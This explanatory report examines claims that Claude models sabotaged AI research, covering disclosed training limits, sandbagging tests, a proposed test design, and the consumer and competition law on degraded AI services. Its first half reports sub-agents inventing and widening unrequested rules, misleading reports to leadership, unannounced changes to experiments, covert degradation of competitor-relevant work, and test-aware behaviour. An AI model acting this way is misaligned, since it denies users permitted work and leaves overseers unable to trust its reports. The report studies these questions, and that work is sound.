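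Overcaution fits the start of the Keeper case well, because the logs show one sub-agent inventing a rule and another widening it. It doesn't explain the misleading reports. Claude may have dropped skin tone from the Slack update just to shorten it, but the November draft gave the leadership false information. Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review and remove its own rules, which helps only users who suspect it has made some.

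His denial was also narrower than the complaints. He denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to do harm, but Kozloski's logs concern what Claude did. A provider can sell an agent that secretly overrides its customers even if it never planned for that to happen.

Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, rejected Arbus's distinction. He replied that quietly making a model worse at tasks that compete with its maker's business is sabotage. He said openly declared refusals are different, though still not good. By that standard, the June safeguard was sabotage. The limits in Fable 5.2 are harder to classify, because Anthropic disclosed them but users can't see when they take effect.

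### The skills Anthropic held back in Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in its launch post of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that during training it had deliberately held back progress in the research skills that "could most directly accelerate AI development". The developer Drew Breunig reproduces the passage in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026). Anthropic named two affected areas: improving the architecture of large language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. It wrote that the new models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5 in these areas.

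Anthropic added that the training had not affected related skills, including agentic coding, hardware development and traditional machine learning research. "We do not alter these capabilities as the model is being served," it wrote. It also pointed to a section of the system card about requests that Fable 5.2 passes to the older Opus 5 with a notice. These requests cover a small set of topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips.

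A model with a limited skill has no better answer to hold back. If it never learned to write very fast kernels, for instance because its developer left such problems out of the training, it will write the same mediocre kernel for a student, a bank or a rival laboratory. Covert interference requires the model, or the software around it, to recognise a certain kind of request and then do worse than it could, as the June safeguard did and a saboteur would.

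A user with one slow kernel can't tell the difference. There is no version of the model without the limit to compare it with, since Mythos customers get the same weights. People who pay for Anthropic's most capable model expect it to be good at everything, and those who missed the two sentences about the weakness in the launch post have no reason to expect one.

The limit probably took away little that customers already had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated that model's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, so Fable 5.2 should be at least about as good as its predecessor even where Anthropic held it back. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tested an early version of Fable 5.2 in September and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on a test of training a small language model quickly,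 and on information from Anthropic.

However, competitors' models may now be better at the restricted work. Breunig cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below the Chinese model GLM-5.3. He thinks Anthropic's concern about dangerous progress is real, but he is open to the idea that the company is also being anti-competitive.

Limiting a skill in training has some advantages over the methods Anthropic used in June. There is no classifier, so innocent requests can't trigger the limit by mistake, and nobody can rephrase a request to get around it. But Anthropic can't lift the limit for a university or a careful competitor without providing a different model. It also applies to Anthropic's own staff when they use Fable 5.2, though the company could train another version for itself.

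These limits don't obviously explain Astropulse's results, because Anthropic named language models and he was training image models. Weakness at writing kernels might explain some slow code, but only if Fable 5.2 wrote that code and the kernels caused the delay.

### Unrequested changes and worthless apologies

Breunig suggests that a model can appear to sabotage work without anyone having planned it. Users complain when a model keeps stopping to ask questions, so providers train models to make assumptions and carry on. A model now makes many choices during a long task and produces more work than anyone can review. Users call this initiative when they like the result, but it can look like sabotage when they don't.

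He had run into this in his own experiments. When he made an offhand remark or noted a question for later, Claude would change several variables in the next run without telling him, and he had to find the changes and run the experiment again. He largely solved the problem by writing instructions that told Claude to ground its hypotheses in observations and change one thing at a time. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and he writes that even models with their guardrails removed fail this way. This is only one person's experience, but it is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic's restrictions are the cause.

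*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a harmless case from June. Simon Willison asked Fable 5 to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar and left the room. When he came back, it was opening windows in Firefox and Safari to reproduce the fault, although he had not told it to use a browser. This kind of initiative is riskier during an expensive training run, where one unannounced change can ruin days of work.

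Breunig suspects that AI companies have trouble noticing the problem. Their engineers help set a model's default assumptions, so even their vague instructions tend to produce what they wanted.

Breunig also warns against treating a model's confession as evidence. Schirano had written that Claude would admit "it was a mistake". Breunig says that a model will almost always apologise to an unhappy user, even for a good decision, and that anyone can check this by pretending to be angry about good work. Questioning a model is still useful when it turns up a forgotten instruction from earlier in the session, because the user can then check the log for it.

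Breunig quotes a related finding from the Fable 5.2 system card. Researchers asked Mythos 5.2 what it thought of its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model endorsed the document but said every time that its endorsement should not be trusted because it had been trained on it. Kozloski's logs are better evidence than any confession because Claude wrote them while working.

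A model that gives up early could also seem to be obstructing research. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the system card as reporting that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The rate alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill, thought it already knew the answer or was reluctant to help. It would be easier to interpret alongside the rates for earlier Claude models and competitors' models on the same tests.

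### Two attempts to reproduce the problem

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to reproduce Astropulse's complaint with 48 six-hour tests on Nvidia H100 chips. Antipov reports that Douglas found no sign of deliberate sabotage. But Claude was more cautious about optimising code, and in three of 24 runs it failed to synchronise the chips before starting work. At that rate, a customer running one such project would have about a one-in-eight chance of encountering the mistake, and could easily take it for sabotage. Because Douglas works for Anthropic, his result would be more convincing if outsiders repeated it.

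Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, published an independent test, *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026). It covers 295 sessions of Claude Code with Opus 5.5, in which Claude got the same tasks with one of three introductions. The first contained only the task. The second added that the code would become training data for a new language model. The third, the "full framing", also included a statement that no human would review the result.

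One task, from the KernelBench benchmark, was to write kernels that gave correct results and ran faster than the standard software. The other was to repair a bug planted in the training of nanoGPT, a small language model. The table combines figures from Du's post and *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Measure | Task only | Full framing |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel success rate, first run (8 model designs) | 92% | 69% |
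| Kernel sessions that hit the 20-minute limit, first run | 5% | 39% |
| nanoGPT sessions that found the right repair | All | All |
| Average steps per nanoGPT session | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Kernel quality fell less when Du repeated the test with 36 designs. The full framing lowered the success rate by only 7%, and the true effect could be anywhere from a 25% fall to an 11% rise. Claude also did worse under the milder framing than under the full one, which is hard to explain if it was reacting to the chance to act unobserved.

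The extra effort was more consistent, with more steps on both tasks and longer kernel sessions. A model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, would be unlikely to work harder. Du suggests that Claude may have spent more time checking its work but leaves the cause open. Customers may pay for the additional steps even if the result is the same.

The test didn't include Fable 5.2, the model with the training limits, or any model from another company. It also had no task outside AI, so Claude might react the same way on any subject when someone says that nobody will check its work. In the first kernel run, comments in the checking script revealed the purpose of the study, and Claude may have read them.

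### How a better test could tell the causes apart

A better test would use pairs of tasks that need the same skill, one inside AI research and one outside it. Speeding up a program that trains a language model could be paired with speeding up a weather simulation on the same chips. Several companies' models would do both, and the testers would calculate

gap = (Claude on AI tasks − Claude on matched tasks) − (other models on AI tasks − other models on matched tasks)

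Suppose Claude succeeds on 60% of the AI tasks and 80% of the matched ones, while the other models average 74% and 79%. The gap is (60 − 80) − (74 − 79) = −15 percentage points. Subtracting the other models' results removes the 5 points by which the AI tasks were harder for everyone, so the remaining 15 points are specific to Claude.

Those 15 points could still come from limited skill or from interference. To tell which, the testers would also give Claude identical tasks with different stated purposes, such as a student's coursework and a rival's next model. They should test Opus 5.5 as well. If Fable 5.2 did much worse than Opus 5.5 on kernels, the limit Anthropic disclosed would not account for the difference.

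| Explanation | Same task, different stated purpose | Matched task outside AI | What reviewers might find in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited skill | No change | Claude does better | Reasonable attempts that fall short |
| Overcaution | Changes if the purpose prompts Claude to make a rule | Can happen there too | A rule that nobody asked for |
| Unrequested initiative | Little change | Happens there too, and with other companies' models | Several unannounced changes at once |
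| Covert interference | Worse when the work would help a rival | Claude does better | A working method abandoned or damaged for no technical reason |

Each task needs many repetitions, which takes a lot of time when projects are long. Douglas's 48 tests took 288 hours in total, so a test like this would probably combine many short tasks with a few long ones. Cornelißen recommends starting a fresh session each time and measuring results separately from steps, time and cost, because a session that runs out of time can look like bad work.

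Reviewers should judge the code without knowing who wrote it or what Claude was told it was for. The testers could mix in human-written code and deliberately sabotaged code to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms or miss sabotage. They should also publish the full logs, including every notice that Opus 5 took over. Without those notices, they might count Opus 5's work as Fable 5.2's.

Claude may also behave differently if it realises it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this from the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Real projects with ordinary file names would therefore make better test material than familiar benchmark puzzles.

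Neither Du's test nor Douglas's meets all these conditions. A test that did would show how Claude usually behaves, but not what happened at Keeper. Independent reviewers would need the complete logs and code history to determine that, because Kozloski would choose what they see in a screenshare.

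## What the law requires when a provider changes a service

Customers who think a provider has made its service worse can complain in public, as Keeper's chief executive did in November 2026, or switch to another provider. Any right to notice, a refund or the old version depends on their contract, where they live and whether the law counts them as consumers. Most of the relevant laws are older than chatbots or very new, so how they apply to a changed model is largely based on legal analysis rather than court rulings.

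### What the contracts allow

Providers write separate terms for different regions, and the European terms are better for users. Outside Europe, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to modify, suspend or discontinue its services "at any time without notice to you". Anthropic accepts no liability for such changes and generally gives no refunds, though it says it will try to give reasonable notice before it stops offering a service.

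OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which also apply outside Europe, promise 30 days' notice of seriously harmful changes to the terms, but not of changes to the service. OpenAI does promise notice and a refund of anything prepaid and unused if it discontinues a service. Removing one model from ChatGPT doesn't discontinue ChatGPT, so this clause probably wouldn't help someone who subscribed to use GPT-4o.

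OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* extend the 30-day promise to the services. These terms apply in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the EEA promise the most. Google says it will change services only for valid reasons and will send customers an email that describes any harmful change and explains when they can end the contract.

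| Terms for consumers | Notice before the service gets worse | What a customer who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside Europe | None promised | Generally no refund |
| Anthropic, EEA and UK | 30 days "where feasible", if the reduction is material | Refund for the unused period, if bought on Anthropic's website |
| OpenAI, outside Europe | None promised unless a service ends | Refund only if a service ends or the law requires it |
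| OpenAI, EEA, Switzerland and UK | 30 days, if the harm is material | No specific refund promised, but statutory rights apply |
| Google, EEA | "Reasonable advance notice" by email | Right to end the contract if the harm is more than minor |

Both Google and Anthropic make exceptions for urgent situations, such as preventing abuse.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If its European terms already included the promise of 30 days' notice, and if losing GPT-4o was a material harm, European users got half the notice they were due. OpenAI could reply that these users suffered no material harm because newer models were better.

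These terms offer little to someone whose work suffered. Outside Europe, Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and OpenAI to $100 or twelve months' fees. In the EEA and Britain, Anthropic also requires individual subscribers to agree not to use its services commercially, and it excludes liability for lost business. A freelance programmer there who lost a week to a faulty update would have trouble recovering the week's income. Companies and API customers have separate business contracts.

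### The European right to leave after a harmful change

EU consumers have rights beyond what providers promise them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, has applied through member states' own laws since January 2022. For services supplied over a period of time, Article 19 limits changes that go beyond keeping the service in "conformity", meaning as good as the contract and the law require. A security patch usually just maintains conformity, but giving a chatbot a new personality goes further.

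The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it. The Directive's introductory recitals mention adapting to new technology or to a larger number of users. Google's list of reasons follows these examples closely. OpenAI's list includes changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services", which would cover almost anything, so a court might not accept it as a reason. Anthropic's European terms say its services "are novel and will change" and mention security, performance and safety. None of the three companies lists saving money as a reason.

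The change also mustn't cost the consumer anything extra. A provider that moved a model to a more expensive plan could fail this test if existing subscribers had to upgrade to keep it.

The provider must tell the consumer clearly about the change, even if it is small or an improvement. Read literally, this forbids silent updates to consumer services in the EU. But providers adjust servers and classifiers all the time, and the Directive doesn't define how small an adjustment must be to not count as a modification. It also doesn't specify whether release notes that few people read are enough notice.

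If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must give reasonable advance notice on a "durable medium", such as an email the consumer can keep. The notice must explain what will change, when, and that the consumer may end the contract free of charge. The consumer has 30 days to end it, counted from receiving the notice or from the change, whichever is later. If the email arrives on 1 March and the change on 15 March, the right lasts until 14 April. If the provider never sends a notice, the 30 days arguably never start.

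A consumer who leaves gets back the price of the unused period. Someone who paid €240 for a year and left after five months would get €140.

Consumers lose the right to leave if the provider lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that version still conforms to the contract. Luka did roughly this in March 2023, when it let earlier Replika customers return to the January version, though not until seven weeks after the change. A clause in which consumers give up their Article 19 rights in advance isn't binding.

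Some bad updates fall under the rules on conformity instead. The European Parliament and Council explain that a service should have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements, and that a defective update counts as a lack of conformity. These rules fit the bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard its reasoning in spring 2026 better than Article 19 does. A consumer can ask the provider to fix such a fault and, if that fails, demand a lower price or end the contract.

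The provider of a continuous service has to prove that the service conformed to the contract when the problem appeared. This could help chatbot users a great deal, because they can rarely measure a moderate decline, while the provider has records of what it changed.

### Free users and the British rules

The Directive also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or comply with the law. Free ChatGPT users probably qualify if OpenAI uses their conversations to train models or choose ads. Someone who opts out of both may have a weaker claim, because OpenAI uses less of their data for its own purposes.

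Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive does not cover people who only see ads in return for access and have no contract with the company, though member states can choose to protect them. OpenAI would struggle to argue that this excludes people who use ChatGPT without logging in, because it tells Europeans that they form a contract simply by using its services. Even where Article 19 applies, the right to leave does little for free users, who can leave anyway and have no fee to recover.

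Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and has no exact equivalent of Article 19. Section 40 of its Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to remain of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described after a trader modifies it. Traders may add or improve features as long as the content still matches its description. The Act also lists terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a trader change a product's characteristics without a valid reason.

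These quality rights mostly cover content that people have paid for. In Britain, Anthropic acknowledges a right to satisfactory quality for paying subscribers, while its EEA terms don't require payment. A court might also treat a hosted chatbot as a service, for which the Act mainly requires reasonable care and skill. Either way, a British subscriber whose chatbot gets worse but still matches its description probably has no statutory right to leave early with a refund, and would have to rely on the provider's own terms.

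### Lower effort and a retired model under Article 19

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February 2026, and Anthropic cut Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March. The two changes lead to different results under Article 19. The table shows how a court might assess each one for an EU consumer who was already paying.

| Condition | Lower default effort in Claude Code | Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
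|---|---|---|
| Valid reason in the contract | Arguable, because Anthropic's terms mention performance | Arguable, because OpenAI's reasons are very broad |
| No extra cost | Probably met | Probably met |
| Clear information | Message in the program and release notes | Public announcement 15 days earlier |
| More than minor harm | Possible on long, difficult tasks | Possible for people who had chosen the model |
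| Old version still available | Yes, by changing a setting | No |
| Right to leave with a refund | Probably not | Arguable |

In the Claude Code case, the exception for keeping the old version probably applied, because a subscriber could restore high effort with one command and for the same fee. High effort used up the subscriber's allowance faster than the lower setting did, but no faster than it had before the change. Many of the people who complained would also have fallen outside the Directive, because it protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. That includes hobbyists but generally not programmers who use Claude Code for work.

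OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning in January 2026 would be harder to defend. OpenAI didn't disclose the cut for 25 days, so it probably failed to inform consumers as Article 19 requires. The accidental cut to the Extended level is closer to a defective update.

The argument about GPT-4o would centre on how much harm its removal did. The recitals call for an objective test based on the purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its type. OpenAI could show that newer models were more accurate and that very few people still chose GPT-4o. A subscriber could answer that OpenAI had sold a choice of models, and that Sam Altman had publicly brought this one back for paying customers in August 2025. This case would be stronger for someone who had joined because of that announcement than for someone who had just grown fond of the model.

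Even a successful claim would bring only a small refund, at most a few weeks' fees for someone who paid monthly. Article 19 doesn't require a provider to keep running a model.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 19. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

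To call an unannounced change deceptive, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to identify a claim that the change made false, or an omission that left customers with a false impression. The FTC would have an easy case against a company that advertised one model and secretly served a cheaper one. A case against a company that promised its "smartest" model and then reduced the model's reasoning would be harder, because the promise is vague and the terms warn that the service may change. Specific assurances carry more legal risk. For example, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models, and regulators could check that claim against its internal records.

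Hidden changes fit one part of the FTC's unfairness test, because customers can't avoid a change they don't know about. But the FTC would also have to show substantial injury. Small losses to many people can qualify, but only if the agency can show that they occurred.

Two older cases involved similar conduct. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for selling "unlimited" mobile data and then drastically slowing customers' connections after they used a certain amount in a month. AT&T paid $60 million to settle the case in 2019. Apple released updates that slowed iPhones with worn batteries, without clearly telling their owners, and in 2020 agreed to pay $113 million to settle an investigation by more than 30 states. Investigators in those cases could measure the speed of a phone or a connection. AI subscriptions rarely come with a promised level of quality, so a regulator would probably need the provider's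 own test results and a record of its changes.

Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, although many state consumer laws let them bring similar claims. OpenAI requires individual arbitration for most disputes with its American users and bans class actions. Few lawyers would take on an individual dispute over just a $20 monthly fee. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, or bring an individual claim in a small claims court. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50.

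These clauses don't bind state attorneys general, who can sue in their own right. Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI, but their lawsuits are still untested and focus on harm to users, not on subscribers losing a version they preferred.

In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept the new plan or cancel, when they could also have kept the old features at the old price. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the older plan. The complaint was about how Microsoft presented customers' options, not about whether it could add AI to the product.

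### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and to provide it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Providers must give businesses that build on a model the information they need to use it. Ordinary subscribers have no right to the documentation or this information. If a model is classified under the Act as capable of causing large-scale harm, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

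The Act is much less clear about which changes require a provider to do something. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current frameworks use terms such as "material" and "substantial" change without tying them to measurable changes in behaviour. The Act does define "substantial modification", but mainly for systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. There it means a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

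For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. Editing a system prompt involves no training. The threshold is meant for other companies' modifications, so it doesn't determine when the original provider has to reassess its own updates.

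A change to a prompt, router or effort setting therefore doesn't by itself require a public notice under the Act, but it could call for an updated safety report if it made a model more dangerous. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks providers of the riskiest models to update these reports when a model's capabilities change materially. Its examples include giving a model new tools or more computing power for each answer. A large increase in reasoning effort could therefore call for an update, while the cuts that subscribers complained about probably would not.

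Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could use these powers to learn what a provider had changed, but the Act doesn't entitle subscribers to a refund because a model has become less thorough. The Digital Content Directive is more useful to a subscriber seeking a refund, because it covers the service as a whole and applies whether the provider changed the weights or the software around them.

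### Meta AI and the WhatsApp order

Consumer law doesn't protect an AI company that buys models from a competitor. If Anthropic gave such a customer a weaker model, the customer would have to bring a claim under its contract or under competition law. EU competition law prohibits a company with a dominant market position from abusing that position, for instance by refusing to supply rivals without good reason or by favouring its own products.

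The closest test so far concerns access to a messaging app. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that on 15 October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving only its own assistant, Meta AI. Italy's competition authority imposed temporary measures in December, according to Politis' *European Commission Sends Antitrust Charges To Meta*, and the Commission opened an investigation the same month. The Commission later extended its investigation to Italy, and so to the whole EEA, as The Brussels Times' *EU escalates antitrust clash with Meta over WhatsApp AI assistant block* (2026) reports.

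Meta readmitted its rivals on 4 March 2026, but for a fee. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission considered the fee equivalent in practice to the ban. Offering access that rivals can't afford may therefore not be enough for a dominant company to satisfy the law, and the same reasoning could apply to deliberately poor access.

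On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the same terms as before October 2025. This was only its second interim order under its current competition rules. To issue one, it has to show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, but it doesn't have to finish its investigation. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

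Meta said it would appeal. Chan reports that the company called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the same service. The objection has some merit, because the order lets even very large AI companies use the service for free. The Commission replies that without the provisional order, smaller competitors could be forced out before it decides whether Meta broke the law.

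### Whether the same rules could reach a weakened model

Proving dominance would be the biggest obstacle to a similar case against Anthropic. The Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently been dominant among consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023. People can't easily leave a messaging app that their friends use. A developer who is unhappy with Claude can switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to an open model, and many already use several. A regulator would have to define a narrower market in which Anthropic had lasting power over customers, and a few months' lead on benchmarks probably wouldn't be enough.

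If Anthropic were dominant, the regulator would next have to show that weakening a model for rivals was an abuse. European courts have traditionally required a company to share its facilities with competitors only when those competitors can't do without them. In a February 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test for platforms that a company has developed for others to use. The Commission similarly stressed that Meta had developed its WhatsApp interface for third parties and had previously let them use it.

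Claude's API partly fits that description, because Anthropic built it for other companies' software. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers from developing competing AI models, whereas Meta's earlier terms contained no such limit on AI assistants. Rivals also kept the access they already had, because the June 2026 limit applied only to the new Claude Fable 5.

Self-preference is another possible argument. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine against Google for promoting its own shopping service in search results and demoting competitors. By analogy, a dominant provider might break the law if it kept a model's full abilities for its own products and gave rivals a worse version. This argument would be harder to make against the limits that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2, because every customer gets the same weights, whether or not they compete with Anthropic. The argument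 would be stronger if Anthropic used an unrestricted version itself to gain an advantage in another market.

American antitrust law would help a rival even less. It generally lets companies choose whom they deal with, even if they have a monopoly. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1985, when it ruled against a ski company that had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor, but it has since described that case as near the outer limit of the law.

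Anthropic would probably defend its limits on grounds of safety. In the Android Auto judgment, the court accepted that a dominant company may refuse access if granting it would endanger the security or integrity of its platform. Blocking fraudulent accounts that copy Claude's answers comes close to this. But Anthropic's main argument rests on a fear of what other developers might do with the systems they build. The Commission has rejected, at least for now, Meta's claim that technical pressures justified excluding rival assistants, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

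An older case is more troubling for Anthropic. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, arguing that they were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court ruled that a dominant company shouldn't act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous when public authorities can enforce safety laws. Anthropic could answer that rules for advanced AI are new and that regulators might act too late. But this argument has been weaker since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to order dangerous models off the European market.

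Even if a court accepted the safety argument, Anthropic would have to show that its limit went no further than necessary. It would have had particular trouble defending the secrecy of the June limit, since Anthropic agreed to replace that limit with a visible one about two days after launch. It would have a better chance of defending a limit with published criteria, a way to appeal and exceptions for rivals with good safeguards.
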